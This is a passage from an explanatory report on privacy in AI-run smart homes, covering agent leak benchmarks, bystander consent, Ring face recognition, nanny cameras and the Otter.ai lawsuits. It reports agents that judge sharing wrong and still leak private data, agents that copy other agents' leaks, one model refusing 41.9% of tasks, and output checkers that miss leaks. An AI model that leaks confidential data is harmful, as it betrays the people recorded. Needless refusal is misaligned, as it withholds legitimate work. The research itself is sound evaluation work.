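The gap between judging and acting also appears with photographs. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, January 2026) contains 1,026 pairs of cases, each pair based on one photograph. In an example from its instructions, a photographer may send a festival picture to a cultural archivist, but not to an employer who is screening the person in it. Wang and Zhang first asked 11 models whether sharing was appropriate, then had them complete the task with simulated tools.

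GPT-5 judged 90% of these cases correctly, yet it leaked the image in 57% of those where it should have withheld it. For GPT-4o, the figures were 89% and 90%. GPT-4o also helped write the cases and scored the answers, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap between judgment and behavior.

### Agents that use email and calendars

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents in June 2026 on a simulated set of personal apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each of the 117 scenarios included information the agent needed to share and information it should have left out. Twelve agents leaked in more than half the scenarios, and the average was 67.9%.

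Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the best at keeping secrets in ImmersedPrivacy. A good score on one kind of privacy test may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on another. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, partly because it refused 41.9% of the tasks.

Some of the labels are debatable. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and message a colleague with what remained. It sent all 12 items, including the vet and the dry cleaner. This was scored as a leak, though the user had arguably asked for it. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made agents fail, and they advise treating the rates as a ranking rather than an estimate of how often agents leak information in everyday use.

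Newer models still leak. In October 2026, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, reported results for 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 office tasks:

| Model, with its release date | Tasks with a leak, first run | At least one leak in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 32.5% or 43.6% | 46.0% or 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 36.9% or 45.0% | 48.1% or 54.1% |
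| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Where a model has two figures, it was run in two different agent programs. The researchers kept only tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked, so these figures don't measure how often models leak in everyday use either. The tasks for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 were different, so the figures don't show that Claude got worse between the two versions.

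On average, agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card details but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The difference matters in a home because what a camera records about a nanny, such as arrival times, lunch and phone habits, looks more like a preference or a booking than a card number.

### Failures to see, recognise and act

A robot could expose the grandparent's pill bottle because it did not see the bottle, did not recognise it as private, or recognised it as private and moved it anyway. ImmersedPrivacy separates the first two causes by asking a model to list everything in a close-up and then say which items are sensitive. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to list the private item in 30% to 34% of cases. Qwen3-Omni-Flash usually listed it, but in 28% to 38% of all cases it then failed to identify the item as sensitive.

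| Failure | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Does not see the object | Closer or sharper pictures | The camera records more of what is private |
| Does not recognise it as private | Tell the agent, or train it on examples | Somebody has to disclose the secret or foresee the case |
| Recognises it but acts anyway | Check the action outside the model | The check can miss things or block useful work |

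The first remedy conflicts with the advice to choose sensors that reveal less, because the robot may have to get close enough to read a letter to find out whether it is private.

Researchers have tried to prevent the last failure with both instructions and outside checks. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, October 2026) compared the two on 389 tasks with five models. Without protection, agents leaked private information in 46.8% of tasks. A general instruction to respect privacy lowered this to 43.0%. The rate fell to 17.8% when a second model checked each outgoing message and could pass it, make it vaguer or block it. This check barely changed how helpful the results were.

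Other studies found that instructions work much better. In *Capable but Careless*, three agents leaked information in 51.7% of the tasks they attempted, but in only 16.2% when asked to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. They also completed more tasks with this instruction. In MPCI-Bench, a prompt that made Mistral Large 3 check privacy norms first cut image leaks from 82.1% to 29.6%. Asking it to reason step by step cut them to 8.6%, but it then shared only 13.4% of the images it should have shared. Instructions take little effort to add and are worth including, but their effect varies too much for a household to rely on them alone.

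Outside checks also need information about the task. Goel and Gurevych tried a filter without it, and the filter removed so much that the share of tasks completed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The check in AgentPrivArena had access to the user's request, which may be why it reduced task completion less. It still failed to register 29.5% of the private facts that agents had read, and Wang and Zhang warn against using it as a defence against an attacker, because messages can go out when the check fails.

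### Discretion within enforced limits

In the invented household, the agent could be allowed to use its own judgement to share less, but never to widen its access. When someone asks whether a parcel has arrived and the doorbell picture also shows the nanny, the agent can answer "yes" without mentioning the nanny. Rules about tool calls don't cover the wording of an answer, but a second model could check the answer before the agent sends it. The fall alarm would not depend on either model's judgement.

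A model's discretion cannot replace limits on access, because the model has to receive information before it can judge whether to keep it private. In AgentPrivArena, unprotected agents read 79.2% of the private facts in their tasks, and with the check in place they still read 74.2%. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents become more likely to share private details after seeing other agents do so, which could matter if the household's agent deals with a shop's or courier's agent.

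A model's idea of what is appropriate may also differ from that of the people it watches. Five PhD-level raters supplied the human ratings for both EAPrivacy and ImmersedPrivacy's second tier, and Shen and colleagues note that the raters' standards were largely American. A nanny may have different expectations, and an agent that answers only to the owner has no way to learn them.

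## Informing and asking visitors, neighbours and passers-by

A household can learn what its visitors expect by telling them which devices record them and asking whether they mind. This works for a friend who comes to dinner, but it is harder with a courier who spends twenty seconds at the door and impossible with most people who walk past.

### What bystanders know and want

For *I would have to evaluate their objections*, Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) ran five focus groups with 21 people and then surveyed 386 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender and race. Of those surveyed, 91% had come across someone else's smart-home device. Respondents rated four types of device in five settings, such as a friend's home or a short-term rental, and disliked the device in only 20% of their answers. One focus-group member welcomed a neighbour's camera because it had helped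 to catch a bicycle thief.

People with less experience of the devices were warier. Those who had neither owned one nor come across someone else's gave a negative answer 42% of the time, compared with 21% for those who had done both. Familiarity may make people more relaxed, or people who dislike cameras may avoid homes that have them.

Participants wanted information above all. About 73% rated it very important to know what data nearby devices would actually collect. The shares were the same for knowing when a device was collecting data and for having a chance to avoid the collection. Only 23% thought it very important that a solution follow social conventions.

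Yao, Basdeo and colleagues (2019) held small group discussions and design exercises with 18 people for *Privacy perceptions and designs of bystanders in smart homes*. They found that bystanders' views of a device depended partly on what they considered normal in someone else's home. *A Bystander's Dilemma* (McDonough, 2019), an undergraduate thesis by one of that study's authors, appears to describe the same sessions. Participants put cut-out pictures of devices on a floor plan to show where they would tolerate them. They also discussed a camera in an Airbnb, a relative's Alexa speaker and a talking toy at a child's play date. The toy worried one participant because she would never have guessed that it could record.

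People may also accept a recording for one use and reject it for another. In *Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), 761 people in the US judged scenarios involving domestic work, shared housing, an overnight visit and an Airbnb. Their answers depended most on who would receive the bystander's data and for what purpose. A friend who accepts a doorbell camera for parcels may therefore object to an agent that uses it to count the friend's visits. Participants also found sharing data from a smart speaker less acceptable than sharing data from a camera or a smart lock, so a visitor might mind the kitchen speaker more than the doorbell camera.

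### Why visitors seldom ask

Participants in Cobb and colleagues' focus groups often imagined the visitor and the owner discussing the device, but only 6 survey participants wrote that they had tried this, while 54 had unplugged, muted or covered a device. Of these actions, 33 participants described doing so in their own home and only 6 at a friend's or relative's. The question was optional, so these numbers show a rough pattern at best.

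A visitor who says nothing may still be uncomfortable. Alshehri and colleagues (2022) found that most bystanders had privacy concerns in other people's smart homes but did not expect the owners to disclose what they did with the data. One of McDonough's participants would unplug a device at his father's house but felt he couldn't do that in anyone else's. A member of Cobb and colleagues' focus groups worried that "you become suspicious just by you voicing your privacy concerns".

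The survey also asked people whether they would turn off or move their own devices if these made someone uncomfortable:

| Who is uncomfortable | Yes | It depends | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone they live with | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| A visiting friend or relative | 65% | 9% | 26% |
| Someone working at the home, such as a courier or babysitter | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| A neighbour | 29% | 16% | 55% |

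These answers concern an imagined request, so people may behave differently when a neighbour actually knocks. The order is still discouraging, because couriers and neighbours have the least choice about coming near the camera.

Participants who answered "it depends" most often wanted to hear the reason for the discomfort first. Many visitors would struggle to give one, since people in the focus groups mostly described a general unease. One former delivery driver said he was "kind of creeped out" when a couple of customers asked him to look left or right so that they could see his face.

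Guests can object to being recorded more easily if the owner raises the subject first and accepts an objection without asking for a reason. Switching off an indoor camera before they arrive is easier still for them, because they don't have to ask.

### What companies provide for bystanders

Manufacturers mostly leave it to owners to inform bystanders and ask for their consent. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) examines the privacy policies of 20 doorbell and camera brands. Eleven brands clearly acknowledged that their devices record people other than the customer, five did so partly and four not at all. None gave bystanders a full way to learn about the recording and object to it. Eight got partial credit, but this required little. Google Nest, for example, got it only for advising owners about notices and consent.

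An earlier count by Alshehri and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that only 2 of 17 manufacturers mentioned bystander privacy in their policies. The two studies used different samples and criteria, so they don't establish a trend. Even if more policies now mention bystanders, many of the new mentions may be disclaimers. SimpliSafe's policy, for instance, makes the customer "solely responsible" for the legality of recordings.

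*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies and screens of 49 apps in 2025, 36 of which could operate cameras. Nineteen policies described sharing data with other users, usually members of the household. None of the apms made any provision for visitors or passers-by, and none let a bystander delete data directly. The average policy would take an adult roughly an hour to read, so a visitor could hardly read it on arrival.

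Researchers have proposed many alternatives. Saqib and colleagues compared the proposals they reviewed with the web pages of major manufacturers. Indicator lights were common, and several cameras had privacy zones or covers. But they found no manufacturer offering an app that shows visitors which devices are nearby, or a tool for negotiating settings.

### Signs, lights and spoken notice

A sign takes the owner a few minutes to put up and requires nothing from the manufacturer. It has to be where people can read it before they come into the camera's view, which may be impossible if the front door opens onto the pavement. Even a well-placed sign only informs people without asking for their consent, and a courier who reads it still has to deliver the parcel.

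Indicator lights require more of visitors, who have to notice them and know what they mean. Saqib and colleagues report that people confuse "off" with "standby", and that a device with several signals can be harder to understand than one with a single light. An owner can also cover the light with tape. Blind visitors may not know there is a device in the room.

A device could inform visitors with a spoken notice. One drawing from Cobb and colleagues' focus groups shows a voice assistant announcing, "You may be getting recorded." But frequent announcements would soon irritate residents, and deaf visitors would miss them.

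A phone can give more detail. Saqib and colleagues describe a prototype by Escher and colleagues in which devices broadcast short Bluetooth messages about themselves. An app on the visitor's phone shows what each device records, how long it keeps the data and whether other companies receive it. The visitor needs the app, and every manufacturer has to support the broadcasts. The broadcasts could also help a burglar find the cameras.

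All of these notices describe what a device is doing now. With an agent, the use that a visitor might object to can come weeks later, when someone asks a question about the recording. A light can't convey this, but a sign can do so in a few words, such as "recordings are searchable".

### Guest modes and a visitor's off switch

According to Saqib and colleagues, Google's speakers had a guest mode that anyone in the room could turn on by voice. In this mode, the speaker stopped saving conversations with the assistant to the owner's account, but it didn't switch off the microphone. Turning the mode on took almost no effort, but visitors had to know the command, and anyone could turn it off again.

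Pierce and colleagues designed a broader guest mode for cameras. It would show visitors where the cameras are, let them switch some off or ask the owner to do so, and hide their faces and voices in the owner's app. PriKey, another prototype in the review, is a device that visitors carry from room to room to see which sensors are active and disable them. Visitors have to carry and use it, and may feel as rude changing someone else's settings as asking the owner to change them.

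The stronger objection to an off switch that any visitor can use is that a thief can use it too. Such a switch makes little sense on a doorbell camera, but it suits a living room, where the owner has invited everyone in. A shutter that guests can see and close does much the same job there without special equipment, provided the owner has told them they may use it.

### Opt-out signals and the recognition paradox

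An opt-out signal would save the visitor from having to say anything. The visitor sets preferences on a phone once, such as "no recording" or "blur my face". When the phone joins the home's Wi-Fi, it compares those preferences with the household's settings. Depending on the design, the software then adjusts the devices, alerts the visitor and the host to the difference, or proposes a compromise.

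Manufacturers would have to do most of the work, agreeing on a signal and making their devices obey it. A visitor without a phone gets no protection, and a device that ignores the signal may look the same as one that obeys it. Saqib and colleagues also note that joining such a system creates a record linking the visitor's phone to the house.

An opt-out is harder to honour when two people stand in front of the camera and only one has opted out, because the camera has to work out which face to blur. If it does this by recognising the person, it has to create a faceprint, a numerical description of a face that it can use to recognise them again. It would then be processing the face of someone who asked it not to. Voices pose the same problem. One proposal, drawn in Cobb and colleagues' focus groups, was for a device to store a voiceprint only "when someone consents", but the device would have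 to compare voices first to do this. One survey participant also pointed out that if the device deletes one side of a conversation, the other side may still reveal what both people were talking about.

The household has several ways around the paradox, which differ in how much they measure:

| Approach | What the software measures | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Blur every face | Where faces are | No faceprints |
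| Blur everyone except people who enrolled | Every face, briefly | Faceprints of those who enrolled |
| Blur only people who opted out | Every face | Faceprints of those who opted out |

The last approach is worst for people who object, because the system has to store their faces, which is what they asked it not to do. Blurring every face avoids this problem because the system can detect a face without identifying the person. The owner then can't recognise a burglar unless the system keeps a locked original for emergencies, in which case the faces are still stored. For parcels, the household's "parcel present" filter removes the need to decide how to handle faces, provided that the pictures don't go anywhere else.

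### Deletion on request

Asking for deletion puts most of the work on the bystander, who has to know about the recording, find the owner and persuade them. The owner then has to find the clip and anything the agent wrote about it. This is easy if the bystander is, for example, a courier who remembers the day and hour. Without a time, the owner might search by the courier's description or face, which would mean looking closely at someone who wanted less attention.

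Some researchers would give bystanders a say earlier. In one design that Saqib and colleagues describe, the owner could open footage from a given period only after everyone whose face appears in it had approved. One missed request could keep the whole household from viewing that footage, and the system would have to recognise every face to send the requests to the right people. Deletion can also hurt the person it is meant to protect, since a recording may be the only evidence a domestic worker or an abused partner has.

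### How Ring and Nest recognise faces

Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, sells a feature that names the people at the door. According to Ring's *Familiar Faces*, the owner sees "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". If a courier came to a door where the feature was on, it would work roughly like this:

1. The courier comes close enough for the camera to see their face clearly. Ring gives the range as up to 3 to 4 metres for its sharper cameras and about 2 metres for older ones.
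2. Software on the company's servers finds the face and compares it with the faces in the owner's library.
3. If it matches a named person, the owner can get an alert with that name.
4. If it matches nobody, Ring adds the courier to the library as a "New Face" and can alert the owner.
5. The owner can type in a name. From then on, the owner can filter the video history for that person, and the name can appear in written descriptions of events.

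As with speaker recognition, face recognition software has to measure every clearly visible face to find a match, even if the owner only wants to know when a grandparent comes home.

Google's Nest cameras offer face recognition too. Liu and colleagues quote the Nest policy, which is addressed to the owner: "You are the controller of these data and Nest is a processor". In European data-protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data and has most of the duties. Google therefore treats the person who bought a doorbell as responsible for meeting those duties to a courier the camera records.

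### Consent that an owner cannot collect

Ring tells owners to notify the people they save as familiar faces, and says that some laws require visitors' explicit consent before the owner turns the feature on. An owner could ask a grandparent and a few friends, but not every future courier, so where such a law applies, the only reliable way to comply is to leave the feature off.

Before the launch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked Ring whether it would seek consent from anyone other than camera owners. Ring referred to its previous answer that customers should follow the law and that the app would remind them to do so. The feature is not available in Illinois, Texas, Quebec or Portland, Oregon, because of their laws. Features of this kind have also led to lawsuits.

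Only the account owner can delete a face from the library, so a courier would have to ask at each household that uses the feature. If a courier delivers to 100 homes a day and one in ten uses it, that makes ten requests for one day's route. Even after a deletion, Ring says that a person who appears again goes back into the library as a New Face. To keep the courier out of the library permanently, the system would have to store the courier's face, which is the same opt-out paradox.

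A central opt-out register would spare the courier the ten requests. But Ring would then have to check faces at every participating door against one list. Ring told EFF that it lacks the technical ability to identify every camera that has detected a given face. That limit protects people from being tracked across a city, and a register could weaken it.

### Thirty days or up to 180

Ring has given two different periods for keeping the faces of people the owner hasn't named. It told EFF that it removes an unnamed profile if the person doesn't reappear within the customer's video storage period, which it gave as 30 to 180 days. Its help page now says that a "New Face" disappears after 30 days without recognition. The current rule is probably 30 days, because the help page is newer and more specific, but the page doesn't explain the difference.

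Under either rule, the time limit restarts whenever the person comes back. A courier who delivers every Tuesday is never away for 30 days, so their profile could be kept for as long as they work that route. The profile of someone who visits only once expires when the limit is reached.

According to the help page, Ring deletes the whole library if the cameras recognise nobody in it for 180 days. In an occupied house, they will recognise somebody almost every day, so a named profile of a friend who stopped visiting two years ago could remain until the owner deletes it. A limit of 50 profiles offers some protection, since a full library can't take new faces until the owner removes some.

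### The companies' case

Ring's face recognition is off by default, and only the account owner can manage it. Ring encrypts the data in transit and in storage, and says it doesn't use the faceprints to train its models. The short range excludes many people on the far side of the street. The strongest argument for the feature is that names make alerts more useful. An owner will probably ignore thirty "person" alerts a day, but an alert that their child is home is worth reading.

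The invented household would gain from that last benefit, because a face match would be better evidence that the child came home than the lock code is. But Ring warns that face matching can misidentify people, so a match would not be proof, and it should certainly not unlock a door.

The other safeguards mainly protect the customer. "Off by default" leaves the choice with the owner. When EFF asked Ring to promise that the default would never change, Ring said only that customers have control. Once the owner turns on the main switch, the feature also covers compatible cameras the household adds later, unless the owner turns it off for each one. So an indoor camera bought later for the grandparent could start learning guests' faces.

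Familiar Faces doesn't work with Ring's end-to-end encryption because the company's servers have to process the faces, and the encryption makes video unreadable to the company. An owner who uses Familiar Faces therefore gives up that protection for everyone at the door. That seems a poor trade for getting one child's name in an alert, when a lock code and a text message would usually be enough.

### A procedure for the invented household

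The two adults can sort people by whether they can be asked in time and whether they could comfortably say no. Guests and next-door neighbours usually meet both conditions. The nanny can be asked in time but, as an employee, may not be comfortable saying no.

For people it can ask, the household could do the following:

1. Invite the neighbours to look at the doorbell's picture on a phone. If it shows their door or garden, tilt the camera or add a privacy zone without asking them to justify the request. Show them again if the camera moves.
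2. Before guests arrive, close the shutter on the living-room camera and mute the kitchen speaker. The camera can't then check on the grandparent after a fall alarm, but the people in the room can.
3. Tell guests in a sentence what is still on, for example: "The doorbell records video, and the camera in here is shut." Mention that they may leave the shutter closed.
4. Before a play date, send the same information to the other child's parents, including any toys that record.
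5. Ask overnight guests separately, since they will be there after the others leave and the adults may want to reopen the shutter.

Couriers, unexpected callers and passers-by need protection that doesn't depend on an answer:

1. Keep face recognition off on every camera, and check the setting after adding a new one.
2. Aim the doorbell camera at the step and mask the pavement.
3. Give the agent only "parcel present", so that nobody can ask it to describe or compare the people outside.
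4. Put a sign where people can read it before they reach the camera's view, with a contact address for deletion requests.
5. When someone asks for deletion, use the time of the visit to find the clip. Delete any description or notification that came from it as well.

If the sign can't be placed outside the camera's view, a parcel box by the gate could let couriers deliver without coming to the door.

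These steps stop software from identifying people, but they don't make them anonymous. The doorbell may still store a clip of the courier's face, and an owner who sees the same person every Tuesday will recognise them without Ring's or Google's software.

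## Nannies, carers and office staff who are recorded at work

Parents can tell a nanny about their cameras before she starts, but objecting might cost her the job. Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues (2025), in *They Didn’t Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids*, interviewed 16 US parents who employed nannies or au pairs. Most said they would not be inclined to hire a candidate who objected to cameras, and some would wonder what she was trying to get away with. A nanny who hates the cameras therefore has a reason to accept them anyway, so parents can't tell from her agreement whether she minds being recorded.

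### A home that is also a workplace

For *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (2022), Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 25 US nannies in late 2019, 22 of whom had worked in homes with indoor cameras running. The nannies gave three reasons why cameras were the parents' decision: homeowners choose the technology in their home, employers set working conditions, and parents decide how to protect their children. A nanny works for people who are all three, so she has little basis for objecting.

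The living room where a nanny works is also where she eats lunch and takes private calls. One nanny whose aunt had died said that in an office job she might have taken the day off to keep some privacy. Instead, she had no privacy as she worked in someone's home with children clinging to her and cameras running.

Most of the nannies did not think parents should have to ask their permission to install a camera. Several still wanted the chance to consent, which often meant knowing about the camera before deciding whether to take the job. Very few felt able to set conditions. One nanny's two current employers had both offered to take their cameras down but made clear that they preferred to keep them, and she left the decision to them. She may have been content with this, since she also said that cameras made her feel protected if a child got hurt.

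Abu-Salma and colleagues found that parents often took a nanny's lack of questions as a sign that she didn't mind the cameras, but nannies kept quiet for fear of looking as if they had something to hide. Most parents said they wouldn't find a question suspicious. Most also thought they should tell a nanny about indoor cameras, but fewer had done so. One family didn't tell their nanny about a second camera because she had accepted the first.

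Both papers draw on the same 25 nannies, so they don't confirm each other. The interviews also predate cameras that describe what they see.

### What AI adds to a nanny cam

He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 UK-based domestic workers for *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*. All regularly encountered AI-driven devices in an employer's home and in their own. The interviews lasted 74 minutes on average. Because people understood "AI" differently, the researchers asked about specific abilities, such as whether a camera could recognise crying.

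All 18 workers worried about cameras that identified them and monitored their work. Some live-in workers found a camera with crying detection worse than an ordinary one. They feared an employer could use its alerts to measure how quickly they reached the child, and bring up the log in a dispute. One said constant monitoring changed her behaviour: "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself."

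Some workers had come across a previous employee's voice history on a smart speaker, and they expected their own to stay behind in the same way. A few employers also asked workers to review what children had said to an AI speaker. This added monitoring to their work, and they could take the blame if they missed something.

Participants also blamed the agencies that place domestic workers for siding with employers and giving no advice on privacy. Contracts used words such as "CCTV", which could cover a camera that detects sounds, without mentioning sound. Several workers felt they could not refuse a heavily monitored placement because they might lose the job, their visa or later placements.

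He and colleagues inspected no devices and interviewed no employers or agencies, so the study shows what workers experienced and feared rather than how the systems were set up. Some of the harshest treatment may also have happened outside the UK. One nanny described a camera in her bedroom and a colleague whose employer slapped her after seeing her on her phone, and that nanny's contract was in a foreign currency.

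### A privacy law that employers turned to their advantage

*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compares 30 interviews from 2022, before Jordan's 2023 data protection law, with 28 from 2025. Sixteen people took part both times. The participants were domestic workers, the households that employ them, policymakers, labour-law experts and activists.

In 2022, employers mostly defended monitoring as a matter of safety and trust. By 2025, some argued that it was legal because the law did not forbid cameras at home. A labour-law expert said of enforcement, "There's a law, but no one checks." Albayaydh and colleagues use the term "compliance paradox" to mean that the law made people more aware of privacy but also gave employers a new way to justify watching their staff.

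Workers objected less openly in 2025 and adapted more, which the researchers attribute to a lack of options. But only seven workers took part that year, four of them for the second time, so a few individuals could account for much of the change. Homes also had more connected devices by then, and the study can't separate their effect from the law's. Workers in Jordan are extremely dependent on their employers, since a migrant domestic worker there needs the employer's written approval to resign or leave the country. A nanny in London or Chicago who can find another job within a month is in a much stronger position.

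### What workers asked for and what employers did

The UK workers made fairly modest requests: somewhere to take a break without a camera, an explanation of what the employer was monitoring and why, and no footage of them on social media. Several wanted employers to erase their recordings when the job ended. The US nannies mostly wanted to know before they started whether there were cameras and how often the parents would check them. A few preferred not to know whether a camera recorded sound, because knowing would make them self-conscious.

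Some employers agreed to adjust their cameras when workers raised concerns. One UK worker got a camera moved from the bedroom to the living room, and reported that "telling them your concerns sometimes works". Other employers refused even to turn a camera, citing security. Workers who couldn't change anything turned their backs to the camera or avoided personal conversations near it.

Footage can also get a worker fired. One US nanny said her employers fired her after the cameras showed her on her phone for about ten minutes while the child played on the floor. She believed the real reason was her religion. None of the 16 parents reported firing anyone over footage.

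### Meeting assistants that record everyone

Office workers face a similar problem when a manager or client turns on a meeting assistant, software that records and transcribes everyone on a call.

In August 2025 Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued Otter.ai, whose assistant works in Google Meet, Zoom and Microsoft Teams. He alleged that Otter broke federal and California wiretap law by failing to get sufficient consent from the people in the conversation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Sued Under Wiretap Laws Over Meeting Transcription Tool* (2025). The case is now a consolidated proposed class action.

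Otter argued that it only provides a service for the account holder or host, so it could not be an outsider intercepting the call. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims proceed. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the claims survived because the complaint plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own purposes, including developing machine-learning models, and on those facts Otter could count as a third-party eavesdropper.

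The surviving claims rest on federal and California wiretap law and on Illinois's biometric privacy law. Judge Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Several plaintiffs had not shown enough reason to expect privacy in their meetings, as Mealey's reported in *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The court has not decided whether Otter did what the plaintiffs allege.

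The reasoning matters to staff because it depends on what the vendor does with a recording. A manager who turns the assistant on may be justified in keeping notes for the company, but can hardly justify letting a vendor train its models on what a junior colleague said. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) pointed out that the same theories could apply to other consumer products that collect users' data and train AI on it. Home speakers might be among them.

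When an assistant appears in the list of participants, people can at least see it and object. Granola, another note-taking company, was sued in July 2026 over software that allegedly takes audio straight from the user's computer and never appears in the meeting. If an owner in the invented household used such a tool for work calls at the kitchen table, the transcript might include the nanny talking to the child in the background. Fireflies.ai, a third company, faces suits in Illinois over biometric data, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*.

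In October, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) described continuing claims against notetakers, voice agents and built-in assistants. *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that some corporate lawyers have started removing notetakers from meetings. Removing one would be harder for an employee whose boss called the meeting.

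### What employment law adds

The European Data Protection Board, which issues joint guidance for the national authorities, also doubts that consent works well in employment. It said in 2020 that employers should not rely on consent for most of the data they process about staff, because employees are unlikely to feel free to refuse. It makes an exception where refusing has no bad consequences at all, such as when a film crew comes to an office and anyone who doesn't want to appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew leaves. A nanny can't move to an equivalent living room, so her employers would have to close the camera's shutter to let her refuse without bad consequences.

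Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as faces and voices. A call centre can't, for example, use a headset that judges whether its agents sound angry. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly, so protecting someone's life or health can qualify, but preventing theft can't. Fatigue and pain don't count as emotions under the Act, so the ban doesn't cover a camera that warns a tired driver.

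That does not cover monitoring that works without inferring emotion, such as software that times how quickly a nanny reaches a crying child or how long she looks at her phone. The Act also exempts individuals from its duties on users when they use AI for purely personal activities. Parents might claim that exemption, though employing someone is arguably not a purely personal activity.

Under UK law, He et al. explain, an employer has to tell a domestic worker about monitoring, give its purpose and use the data only for that purpose. They cite Article 15 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, but the duty to inform people is in Articles 13 and 14. Article 15 gives people a right to copies of their data. The UK regulator also tells employers, in older guidance called the Employment Practices Code, to weigh their need for surveillance against the intrusion. The workers' accounts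 suggest that private households rarely give notice or weigh the intrusion, and some households may argue that the law's exemption for household activities covers them.

### Choices for an employer

Since a worker's yes proves so little, the employer has to set limits that hold even if she never asks for them:

| Choice | What the worker gains | What the employer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No recording where people rest, sleep or wash | Somewhere to stop performing for a camera | Footage of accidents there |
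| Notice before hiring | A chance to ask questions or decline | Perhaps some candidates |
| No use for routine discipline | A short phone call doesn't become evidence | An easy way to check small complaints |
| Access to her own recordings | Proof against a false accusation | Time, and some privacy of others in the picture |
| Set hours with sensors off | Privacy she can count on | Continuous coverage |

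Bernd and colleagues suggest that parents tell a nanny at hiring where the cameras are, whether they record sound, how long recordings are kept, how often the parents look and whether they use the footage to supervise. If the household uses an AI agent, the parents should also say whether it writes descriptions of the recordings and whether anyone can search them. They need to repeat the notice when the software changes, because an update can enable an existing camera to recognise crying without changing how the camera looks.

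The rule on discipline needs an exception for serious harm to a child. For anything less, parents can raise the problem with the nanny directly. The nanny could get access through an "in-home worker" account, Abu-Salma and colleagues' term for a ready-made profile with limited rights. Parents in their study were open to letting a nanny watch the nursery camera but not to letting her delete anything, so a view-only account is the more likely compromise.

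An office can apply much of this to meeting assistants. The host can ask before starting one, let anyone stop it without giving a reason, and keep it out of appraisals and conversations about health.

### A narrower grant for the nanny

Parents have good reasons for wanting to know what happens at home, and it is understandable to feel uneasy about leaving a child with a near-stranger. Those in Abu-Salma and colleagues' study wanted to see that their children were safe, deter abuse and have evidence if something went wrong. Many nannies valued the evidence too. These findings come from interviews, which can't establish whether cameras prevent harm.

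In the invented household, most of these needs require much less than an open camera:

| What the parents want | Wide access | Narrower arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| To know the child is home | The afternoon's doorbell clips | "Child's code used today" |
| To help after an accident | Living-room camera all day | Camera on for a few minutes after a fall alarm, or when the nanny presses a call button |
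| To hear how the child is | Live video at any time | A message from the nanny at an agreed hour |
| To settle a dispute | A searchable archive | The clip from that alarm or call, which they watch with the nanny |

The setup in the second row would work only if the shutter on the living-room camera stayed open, so the nanny needs a light that shows when the camera is on. She can press the button if she wants a recording for her own protection, but that choice is meaningful only if the parents never ask why she didn't press it.

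The agent gets no signals beyond its current three, so it can't report when the nanny arrived. The parents could still find out from the doorbell's own app, and no setting on the agent prevents that. The nanny's contract should therefore say that the parents won't search recordings for her movements, and the parents should leave written descriptions switched off for the living-room camera.

This arrangement would not catch a nanny who mistreats the child, since she wouldn't press the button. The child here is school-age and can talk about the afternoon, and a grandparent lives in the house. With a baby, the parents might reasonably want a camera in the playroom during working hours, provided they tell the nanny and let her use it as a baby monitor. They could watch it live without storing the video or asking an agent to summarize her performance.

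## What the law asks of owners and companies

The parents' promise not to search recordings for the nanny's movements is part of a contract. Couriers and neighbours have no contract with the household, so they have to rely on general law. In Europe, an owner can take on legal duties as soon as a camera films beyond the home. In the United States, recording sound is usually a bigger legal risk for an owner than recording pictures. The current disputes there over faceprints are between bystanders and manufacturers.

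### When a European owner has duties

Neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor the version the UK kept after leaving the EU applies to "a purely personal or household activity", such as keeping family photographs or an address book. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how far this exemption covers home cameras.

František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose windows had been broken several times, mounted a camera under the eaves of his house. It recorded video without sound and covered the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. When someone broke another window with a catapult, Ryneš gave the recording to the police, who used it to identify two suspects. One of them challenged the recording. The court held that a camera covering even part of a public space is not a purely household activity. The case concerned an older directive, but the GDPR uses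 the same words.

An owner who loses the exemption can still film legally, without the courier's consent. The court noted that protecting one's family and property can be a legitimate interest. The owner has to show that the camera is necessary for that purpose and not too intrusive, tell people about it, and answer their requests.

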